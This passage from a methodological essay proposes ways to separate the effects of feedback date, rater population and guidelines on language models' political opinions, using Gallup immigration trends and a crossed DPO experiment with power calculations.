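and the solution is *Y* = 3 years and *S* = 0.35. With only the first question, any combination from ten years and no group members to zero years and half the pool would have fitted.

Before comparing signs, the researcher has to code all the answers in one direction, for instance by always counting the liberal answer. The regression can also mislead in ways the correlation doesn't reveal. If guidelines mostly cover subjects on which liberals also differ most from the public, a guideline effect will inflate *S*. Sharpening distorts the shifts too, so log-odds are again safer than percentages.

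### Immigration opinion reversed twice

Attitudes to immigration in the United States are a good candidate for this test. Gallup has asked since 1965 whether immigration should increase, decrease or stay the same. Younis reported in *Americans Want More, Not Less, Immigration for First Time* that 34% wanted an increase and 28% a decrease in 2020. The table shows the percentage who wanted a decrease in each year since then.

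| Year | Everyone | Democrats | Republicans | Democrats' gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 28 | 13 | 48 | −15 |
| 2021 | 31 | 12 | 57 | −19 |
| 2022 | 38 | 17 | 69 | −21 |
| 2023 | 41 | 18 | 73 | −23 |
| 2024 | 55 | 28 | 88 | −27 |
| 2025 | 30 | 16 | 48 | −14 |
| 2026 | 29 | 19 | 48 | −10 |

The totals and the 2026 party figures come from Gallup's *June Wave 1* (2026). The party figures for earlier years come from Gallup's *U.S. Immigration Views Remain Mixed and Highly Partisan* (2022) for 2020 and 2022, Gallup (2021) for 2021, VOA's *Poll* for 2023, and Gallup's *Surge in U.S. Concern About Immigration Has Abated* (2025) for 2025.

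Between 2021 and 2024, the share of the public wanting less immigration rose by 8 points a year, while Democrats were always less likely than the public to want it. If the raters are the same kind of people, feedback from 2024 should therefore make a model favor reducing immigration more often than feedback from 2021 would. A more Democratic pool of raters should have the opposite effect. From 2024 to 2025, the share wanting less immigration fell by 25 points, so later feedback and a more Democratic pool should again change the model in the same direction.

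The pattern over the whole period is even more useful, because a pool that was slowly becoming more educated or more liberal wouldn't produce a peak in the middle. If the date of feedback matters, models tuned on feedback from 2021 and 2025 should give similar answers, and a model tuned on feedback from mid-2024 should differ from both. The swings are also large enough to detect, unlike the changes on most questions.

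Graduates and young adults lean the same way as Democrats. In 2024, 49% of graduates and 38% of adults under 35 wanted less immigration, compared with 55% of everyone. By 2026 the figures were 23% for graduates, 25% for adults under 35 and 29% for everyone, so the gap between young adults and everyone had shrunk from 17 points to 4. The researcher should use the group gap from the year of the feedback, not an average over the decade.

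A change in the mix of raters could still hide the rise. If 70% of raters had been Democrats and 30% Republicans in 2021, about 26% of them would have wanted less immigration. If all the raters had been Democrats in 2024, the figure would have been 28%, a rise of 2 points, compared with 24 points among the public.

Raters' own groups don't always follow the public trend either. Public agreement that immigration is a good thing for the country fell from 70% in 2022 to 64% in 2024, rose to 79% in 2025, and fell to 73% in 2026. Among Democrats it was 86% in both 2022 and 2024, and Gallup's *Americans' Support for Immigration Down, Still Strong* gives 91% for both 2025 and 2026. Feedback on this question from a pool of Democrats would therefore vary little with its date. By contrast, Democrats' support for hiring many more Border Patrol agents fell from 70% to 27% between 2024 and 2026, while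 Republicans' support fell only from 95% to 90%. On questions like these, a group's own trend predicts its feedback better than the public trend does.

Part of the swing may reflect a change in the level of immigration rather than a change in values. The question asks about immigration relative to "its present level", and Gallup links the fall in 2025 to the sharp drop in illegal border crossings. Someone who wants the same number of immigrants every year would have answered "decreased" in 2024 and "present level" in 2025. A rater who judges chatbot answers might make the same adjustment. The feedback would then reflect its date, but through the rater's knowledge of current events more than through a new attitude. The question about whether immigration is a good thing is less affected by this problem, though its swings are smaller.

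Polling methods also changed, since Gallup weighted its 2026 sample by party identification and its 2024 sample not. This can't explain much. If we apply the 2026 answers of Democrats, independents and Republicans to the 2024 mix of parties, 29% want less immigration, which equals the published figure. Nearly all of the 26-point fall therefore happened within the three groups. (People can change what they call themselves, so party is a less stable basis for this calculation than birth year.)

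Immigration alone isn't enough for the regression. Adding its 2021–2024 trend to the five questions changes their correlation from 0.8 to about −0.7, but the result then depends mostly on one subject. Same-sex marriage may be another useful question, now that overall support has slipped in Gallup's polls while support among Democrats remains well above the public's. Ideally, a researcher would have a dozen such questions on unrelated subjects.

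Existing collections allow a rough first test. PRISM's participants rated answers in late 2023, between a poll in which 41% of Americans wanted less immigration and one in which 55% did. Community Alignment's American raters worked in 2025, when the figure was 30%. If date were all that mattered, support for cutting immigration should be at least 11 points lower among these raters than among PRISM's American participants. However, the two groups chose between different answers, only some of which concerned immigration, and without data on the politics of PRISM's participants, nobody can rule out that the groups differed in party makeup.

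### Filling in missing survey years

The regression needs a trend for every question, but surveys often drop questions or add them late. In the GSS data used in *AI-Augmented Surveys* (Kim and Lee, 2023), 60% of questions appear in only one year and 17% in two. Kim and Lee trained a model to estimate answers for the missing years, using the answers that 68,846 people gave to 3,699 questions between 1972 and 2021.

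Their system uses Alpaca-7B, a tuned language model whose parameters stay fixed, to turn the text of each question into an embedding (a list of numbers). It learns an embedding for each respondent and each survey year from the GSS answers. It then combines the three embeddings to predict the chance that a given person would agree with a given question in a given year, and averages these predictions using survey weights.

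To test it, the researchers hid all the answers to some questions in some years. The estimate was within 3 points of the real figure in 50.6% of cases and within 5 points in 73.6%. The average error was 3.4 points for gaps between known years, 4.6 for years before the first known one and 4.9 for years after the last. GSS data on the same-sex marriage question they used start only in 2006, but the estimates for earlier years followed the gradual rise in other organisations' polls.

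That accuracy is impressive for filling a gap in a chart, but a trend is the difference between two figures. If the model estimates both figures and each is off by about 4 points, the change between them will typically be off by nearly 6, unless the errors are in the same direction and partly cancel. Over ten years, this is an error of about 0.6 points a year, as large as many real trends.

Filled-in years could also undermine the choice of questions. When a question has only one known year, the model infers the others from similar questions and from respondents with similar answers, so the estimated trend will tend to resemble the trends of related questions. The exceptions, where opinion moves away from liberals, are the most useful questions for the regression, but their trends are probably the easiest to smooth away. Kim and Lee found an average error of only 4.5 points on volatile questions,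 which suggests the problem is limited, but their data end before immigration opinion reversed in the 2020s.

It isn't clear how much the model learns about dates. When the researchers shuffled the survey years, the model's score for telling people who agreed from people who disagreed fell only from 0.857 to 0.849 (0.5 is chance). Shuffling the respondents reduced it to 0.720. This comparison may understate the role of time, because each GSS respondent belongs to one survey year, so the numbers for a respondent can contain information about that year. Even so, a high score for predicting individuals is weak evidence about trends.

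Estimates of the group gaps can also be wrong. The model made people within most demographic groups look more alike than they are, and it predicted the opinions of racial minorities and people with less education or income less accurately. A researcher who used it to compare the opinions of young, liberal graduates with everyone else's would have more accurate predictions for one side of the comparison than for the other.

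Using Alpaca-7B is also somewhat circular, because it learned from answers by text-davinci-003, one of the tuned models whose contemporary opinions need explaining. Kim and Lee use it only to represent the wording of questions, so its opinions may have little influence on the estimates. Asking a current chatbot what Americans thought in 1994 would be riskier. A model that projects today's attitudes onto the past would make the trend look flatter, and the regression would give the wrong number of years. The main analysis should take its trends from real survey answers, with filled-in years used only to check whether the result changes.

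## An experiment that varies date, raters and guidelines independently

A research group that collects its own feedback can avoid most of these problems. It can show the same answers to two kinds of raters, at two dates and under two sets of guidelines, then tune a separate model on the feedback from each combination. Ali and colleagues did this but varied only the kind of rater. Varying the date and guidelines as well gives a *crossed design*, which includes every combination of rater type, date and guidelines.

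### What stays fixed and what varies

The group starts with an open base model, so it can keep a copy for years, and fine-tunes it once. It then writes a few hundred prompts about public issues, each with two answers that take opposite sides but match in length and tone. All raters choose between the same answers on the same form, because even the form can affect the result. When Ali and colleagues reduced their five-point toxicity ratings to "agree" or "disagree", tuning lowered toxicity by 18% less than with the full scale.

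The group collects ratings twice, once now and once some years later. Each time, it recruits a crowd pool of the kind of people who usually sign up for such work, and a representative pool matched to the public by age, education, politics and religion. Half of each pool gets guidelines that ask only for a personal preference, and the other half gets a detailed rulebook like one a company might write. This makes eight sets of ratings, or *cells*.

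The group tunes models on each cell by DPO, with the same settings and number of judgments. The number matters because the amount of training text can itself change a model's behaviour, as *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) found. The group can do all the tuning after the later ratings are in, so that new software or hardware doesn't add to the apparent effect of the date. Every model then answers the same opinion questions.

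The researchers can assign guidelines to raters at random, so the guideline effect comes from a randomised experiment. The period and population effects rest on comparisons between groups of people who may also differ in unrecorded ways, because the researchers can't assign anyone to a party or a year.

All cells should start from a fine-tuned model that does not already lean strongly to one side. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained models on mixtures of the answers that most Democrats and most Republicans give to Pew questions. When a model already had a strong lean, DPO on a balanced mixture left most of that lean in place. A shared lean could therefore hide real differences between the cells. To avoid this, the researchers used a balanced mixture for the earlier stages in their main experiments, and a crossed experiment could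 do the same.

They also found that on questions the training data didn't cover, the models' answers followed the mixture mainly when each side supplied between 30% and 70% of it, and changed little outside that range. The best issues for the experiment are therefore those that divide raters fairly evenly.

### A worked example

Here are invented results for the guidelines that ask for a personal preference. The figures are the tuned models' average support for some policy:

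| | Crowd pool | Representative pool | Crowd minus representative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early date | 66% | 58% | 8 points |
| Late date | 69% | 62% | 7 points |
| Late minus early | 3 points | 4 points | |

From the early date to the late one, support rises by 3 points with crowd raters and by 4 with representative raters, for an average period effect of 3.5 points. Support is higher with crowd raters than with representative ones by 8 points at the early date and 7 at the late one, for an average population effect of 7.5 points.

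The *interaction* measures how much the effect of the date depends on who the raters are. It is the difference between the two changes over time, 3 − 4, or −1 point. With no interaction, we could predict the fourth cell from the other three, because representative raters would have moved by 3 points like the crowd, from 58% to 61%, instead of to 62%. A small negative interaction like this could arise if the crowd had already adopted an opinion that the rest of the public was still moving towards.

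A large interaction makes the averages misleading. If support had risen by 10 points with crowd raters and fallen by 3 with representative ones, the average period effect would still be 3.5 points, but it would describe neither pool.

A developer that switched from crowd raters at the early date to representative raters at the late date would see support fall from 66% to 62%, even though support rose within each pool between the two dates.

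The rulebook adds four more cells. Suppose support there is 80% with the crowd pool and 79% with the other pool at the early date, and 81% and 80% at the late date. These four cells average 80%, compared with 63.75% under the other guidelines, so the guideline effect is about 16 points. The period and population effects are only 1 point each under the rulebook, because it leaves raters little room for their own opinions.

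### Who counts as "the same raters" later

The late ratings can come from the people who gave the early ones or from new people who resemble them. These choices answer different questions:

| Late raters | What stays the same | What changes besides the year | Question answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same individuals | Year of birth | They are older and more practised | Have these people changed their minds? |
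| New people of the same ages | Age, education and politics | They belong to a later generation | How would later feedback from the same kind of pool differ? |
| A new representative sample | The match with the public | Generations, and the public's mix of ages, education and politics | How would later feedback from the whole public differ? |

Measuring the period effect as defined earlier requires new raters of the same ages. Reusing the original raters would miss the part of the change that comes from generational replacement. On Downey's 15 survey questions, the average number of conservative answers would fall over five years by about 0.33 in a pool with constant ages, but by only about 0.08 among the same individuals.

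In the crossed design, a new representative sample at the late date also reflects changes in the public's makeup. If more people have degrees by then, more of the late representative pool will too. To estimate the strict period effect, researchers can weight the late raters in each pool to match that pool's early mix of ages, education and politics, and report the results with and without the weights. The crowd pool needs weighting too, because the people who sign up on a platform in 2030 may differ from those who signed up in 2026.

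Another drawback of re-contacting raters is that many don't come back. Suppose 60% of 1,000 early raters support a policy, and 500 of them return. If 65% of those 500 supported it the first time and nobody has changed their mind, support appears to rise from 60% to 65%. Comparing the returning raters' new answers with their own earlier ones removes this false rise, but the result then applies only to the kind of people who return.

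Replacing missing raters with newcomers can create a new difference between the dates. During the labelling for *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), a new rater marked 66.7% of items as stigmatising, while two returning raters marked 30.0% and 24.7%. This person may simply have been strict, and one newcomer can't show how newcomers behave in general, but the case shows how much a single replacement can change the ratings of a small pool.

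Practice may also change raters. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), people who labelled attempts at social influence worked significantly faster when they repeated the task. Agreement rose slightly among the experts and hardly changed among the non-experts.

The group can estimate the combined effect of practice and drop-out by adding new raters born in the same years as the returning ones. If the returning raters' feedback produces 68% support and the newcomers' feedback produces 65%, the 3-point difference can't come from age, generation or the date, since both groups share all three.

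Experience with AI is harder to separate from the date, because new raters in 2030 will have used chatbots for longer than new raters in 2026 had. They may be tired of a style that earlier raters liked, or have picked up opinions from chatbots. These effects are arguably part of the period effect, but they differ from a change in public attitudes towards, say, immigration. If the raters report how often they use chatbots, the group can check whether light users changed as much as heavy users.

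### How many training runs the experiment needs

Training involves chance, for example in the order of the examples, so two models tuned on identical feedback can differ. A number called the *random seed* controls this chance. The group must repeat each cell with different seeds to learn how much of a difference between cells is noise.

For a two-by-two table, the standard error of an average effect is the standard deviation between runs divided by the square root of the number of runs per cell. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% significance level, the effect must be about 2.8 times its standard error. This gives

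runs per cell = (2.8 × standard deviation ÷ effect)²

With a standard deviation of 3 points and an effect of 3.5 points, each cell needs 5.8 runs, which rounds up to six, or 24 runs across the four cells. Detecting a 3.5-point period effect under each of the two sets of guidelines would take 48 runs. A total of 24 would be enough to detect an effect of that size averaged over both sets.

Interactions take far more runs to detect. The standard error of an interaction is twice that of an average effect, and the interaction in the example is only 1 point, so detecting it would take about 280 runs per cell. With six runs per cell, the group could detect an interaction of about 7 points, so it would at least notice if the two pools were moving in opposite directions.

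The 3-point standard deviation is an assumption, but it falls within the range that Liu, Xu and colleagues measured. They repeated their training with three seeds for each of three base models:

| Training | Standard deviation between runs | Runs per cell to detect 3.5 points |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, then DPO (OLMo) | 1.2 points | 1 |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO (Llama or Qwen) | 2.3 points | 4 |
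| The assumption above | 3 points | 6 |
| Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, then DPO (OLMo) | 7.6 points | 37 |

DPO straight after fine-tuning looks like the best choice for this experiment, but each cell would still need more than one run to measure the noise. The estimates are rough because each comes from only three seeds. They also cover agreement with Democrats across many questions, and answers to any one question probably vary more.

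Other experiments suggest that assuming less noise would be unwise. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) fine-tuned the same small Llama model on the same data with different seeds. In the most extreme case, the model's harmfulness score was 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed, though part of this gap came from randomness in its answers. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the variation between training runs was about twice the error bar that researchers usually quote. Before recruiting anyone, a group could run six seeds on existing feedback and use the result to plan the full experiment.

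### Why the raters need resampling too

If all six runs in a cell use the same people's judgments, the differences between runs measure only how much the training varies, not how much the result would change with another sample of raters from the same population. A late pool that happened to contain unusually many supporters of a policy would raise support in all six models, and the group could mistake this for a period effect.

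In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters when researchers use human ratings to compare two models. They drew many new samples from existing collections of ratings. In some simulations they kept track of which person gave each rating, and in others they treated the ratings as unrelated. On a collection of toxicity ratings, keeping track of the raters increased the number of ratings needed for a significant result from 500 to 2,500 on several measures. On a collection of safety ratings, it raised one p-value from 0.019 to 0.045. Their study compares models and doesn't tune them, but the same reasoning applies to tuning, because a rater who is strict about one answer will often be strict about the next.

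The simplest solution is to divide the raters in each cell at random into as many groups as there are runs. Each run then gets its own raters as well as its own seed, and the variation between runs includes both kinds of chance. The next table assumes that training alone has a standard deviation of 3 points, that the public is evenly split, and that the models copy their raters' average opinion:

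| Raters per run | Combined standard deviation | Runs per cell | Raters per cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.8 points | 22 | 2,200 |
| 250 | 4.4 points | 13 | 3,250 |
| 500 | 3.7 points | 9 | 4,500 |

Four cells would therefore need at least 8,800 people, nearly six times as many as took part in PRISM. The group can reduce this number by averaging over dozens of questions, because a sample that happens to be too supportive of one policy need not be too supportive of another. It can also match the samples by party and age, which prevents the chance differences that would distort the results most.

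Using the same raters in every run would mean recruiting fewer people, but it would limit the experiment's ability to detect an effect. With only 500 raters per cell, all used in every run, the chance of detecting a 3.5-point effect would be about one in three even with unlimited runs, because more runs average out only the noise from training.

Hiring fewer raters and asking each for more judgments doesn't help much. *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (2021) compared studies with the same total number of judgments and found that the chance of detecting a difference dropped sharply when only a few raters took part. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) similarly recommends more ratings per item when evaluating models on a fixed budget, since collecting as many as 100 per item can give more reproducible results than rating more items fewer times. For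 this experiment, a few hundred pairs of answers with many raters for each would be better than thousands of pairs with three raters each.

### What repeat ratings have found

Researchers rarely ask people to rate the same material twice. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, searched more than 80,000 publications on language processing and found only 56 that reported how well raters agreed with their own earlier labels. When these publications stated or implied the interval between the two ratings, raters had usually done both in the same session.

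In their own experiment, raters labelled 50 texts as offensive or not, then labelled them again two weeks later. They gave the same label 74.4% of the time, only slightly more often than two different raters agreed with each other (68.3%). The researchers had picked hard cases, texts on which earlier raters had disagreed. Of the 30 people who started, only 16 finished both rounds of this task and three others.

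Even with inconsistency on this scale, a change of a few points can be measured, because switches in opposite directions largely cancel. If 1,000 evenly split raters return and a quarter of them switch sides at random, the overall share typically changes by about 1.6 points. Two separate samples of 1,000 would typically differ by 2.2 points, so getting the same precision with new raters would require samples about twice as large.

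Abercrombie and colleagues suggest that when values really change, for example after an event like the #MeToo movement, raters will agree with one another at each date but disagree with their own earlier labels. Yet 14% of the offence texts already showed this pattern after two weeks, when values had presumably hardly changed. A group that uses this test should therefore repeat some of the ratings after two weeks at each date. Only disagreement beyond the two-week level could count as evidence of a change over the years.

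Studies with longer intervals between ratings have mostly covered other subjects. Inel, Draws and Aroyo (2023), in *Collect, Measure, Repeat*, compared repeated ratings for nine datasets. In five of them, people picked the concepts that were relevant to a news video, and the researchers repeated the task twice at intervals of at least three months. Raters within a round agreed only modestly, but the average scores from different rounds correlated at 0.85 or more. Averages can be stable even when individual raters disagree, which is encouraging for an experiment that depends on them.

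Another dataset in the same work contained judgments of facial emotions from raters in Mexico City, Kuala Lumpur and Budapest and from an international group. The scores from these pools correlated only weakly in most comparisons. The choice of raters seems to have mattered more than a three-month gap, but the tasks were different, so the comparison is only suggestive. The longest gap, about 20 years, was for ratings of word similarity, which have little to do with social attitudes.

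For toxicity, *Modeling subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in toxic comment identification* (2023) says it is still unclear whether raters would disagree in the same way about the same data at a different time. None of these repeat studies tuned models on the early and late ratings, so they can inform the design of the experiment but can't replace it.

### Collecting the early ratings now

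Nobody can collect feedback from a past year. Today's raters, if asked to judge answers as people would have in 2015, would report what they now think people believed then. A 25-year-old rater in 2026 was about 14 at the time. Older raters would have to set aside what they have learned since, including which side of an argument later won. Naming a year in a current language model's prompt recovers only part of the real change in opinion, so current models can't replace raters from 2015 either. Vintage models can supply older text, but not the judgments of people from the period.

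Some early ratings already exist, though. Ali and colleagues have published ratings from 2024 and early 2025, and they recorded the raters' politics. Another group could recruit a similar pool and show it the same answers with the same definitions. This would give a gap of about two years almost immediately, though more for judgments of tone than for positions on public issues. Repeating Anthropic's comparisons from 2022 would give a gap of about four years, but without matching records of who the raters were, it would mix the effect of the period with the effect of the population.

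To allow later comparisons, researchers could archive a fixed set of answer pairs and have a new sample of people rate them every year. They would also need to archive the exact guidelines, the recruitment rules and screenshots of the rating form. For each judgment, they would record the date, an anonymous rater code and the rater's answers to some standard survey questions. They would store the base model and the training code as well.

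An old psychology experiment suggests that such an archive can remain useful for decades. For *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values* (1927), Louis Thurstone gave 266 University of Chicago students a sheet of definitions and asked them which of two offences was more serious, for all 171 pairs of 19 offences. About 70 years later, Stone gave the same pairs and definitions to 260 college students for *Thurstone's Crime Scale Re-Visited* (2000). The seriousness scores from the two dates correlated at 0.51, and bootlegging showed the clearest drop in seriousness.

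A correlation of 0.51 means that the scores from one date account for only about a quarter of the variation in the scores from the other, so a good deal had changed, although Stone calls the similarity remarkable. The scale's endpoints are the least and most serious offences, so it can show that students came to see bootlegging as less serious than other offences, but not whether they became more lenient about all of them.

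The raters were college students both times, but far fewer young Americans went to college in the 1920s. Groups with the same label can therefore come from different parts of society at different dates, which is another reason to record the raters' education and politics in detail.

A rater in 2036 may also reject an archived answer from 2026 because it sounds like an old chatbot. If both answers in a pair have the same style, this should affect them about equally, and the rater's choice will still depend mostly on which side each answer takes.

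### Checks to register in advance

With dozens of models and questions, a research group could find a comparison to support almost any conclusion, so it should publish its plan before looking at the late ratings. The plan should name the main questions, the number of runs, the rules for excluding careless raters and the mix of raters it will average over.

The plan should include questions with opposed trends and group gaps, plus some *neutral questions*, on which we expect no period effect. One example is approval of working wives, which at its recent pace would rise by only about 0.3 points in five years. If the late models' approval is 3 points higher, something other than public opinion probably changed, perhaps the platform's users or the way raters read the form. Pairs of answers about cooking or travel that differ only in length or formatting would show whether raters' taste in prose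 had changed.

Shuffling the dates tests whether a difference could be due to chance. If every run has its own raters, the group can take the finished models and randomly reassign the labels "early" and "late" within each pool, many thousands of times. The real period effect should be larger than at least 95% of the effects from the shuffled labels. The group should also tune a few models on early and late raters mixed together and randomly divided in two. Any consistent difference between those halves would point to a mistake in the procedure. Neither test can detect a change in the platform or the form, because such a change coincides with the date, so the group needs the neutral questions to check for one.

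The experiment should also control for the order of the answer options. Liu, Xu and colleagues trained their models on numbered options and then tested them with the options reversed. In most cases this reversed the apparent effect of the training mixture, because the models had learned to favour certain numbers as well as certain opinions. Three ordinary tuned models from other developers also chose differently under the reversed order than under other formats on about half of the questions. The group should therefore put each side of an issue first in half of the training pairs, and commit in advance to averaging over both orders in the test. Free-text answers to the same questions would show whether the effect depends on having options at all.

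The last check is to repeat the tuning with a second base model from another developer, which requires more runs but no new ratings. Liu, Xu and colleagues found that Llama, Qwen and OLMo all exaggerated the majority opinion in their training data, but the noise differed greatly. When reinforcement learning came before DPO, the standard deviation was 1.8 points for Qwen and 7.6 for OLMo. The plan should therefore set the number of runs for each base model separately. It should also say how the group will interpret a period effect that appears in only one of them. Because the feedback is identical, the difference would have to come from the base model or from chance.
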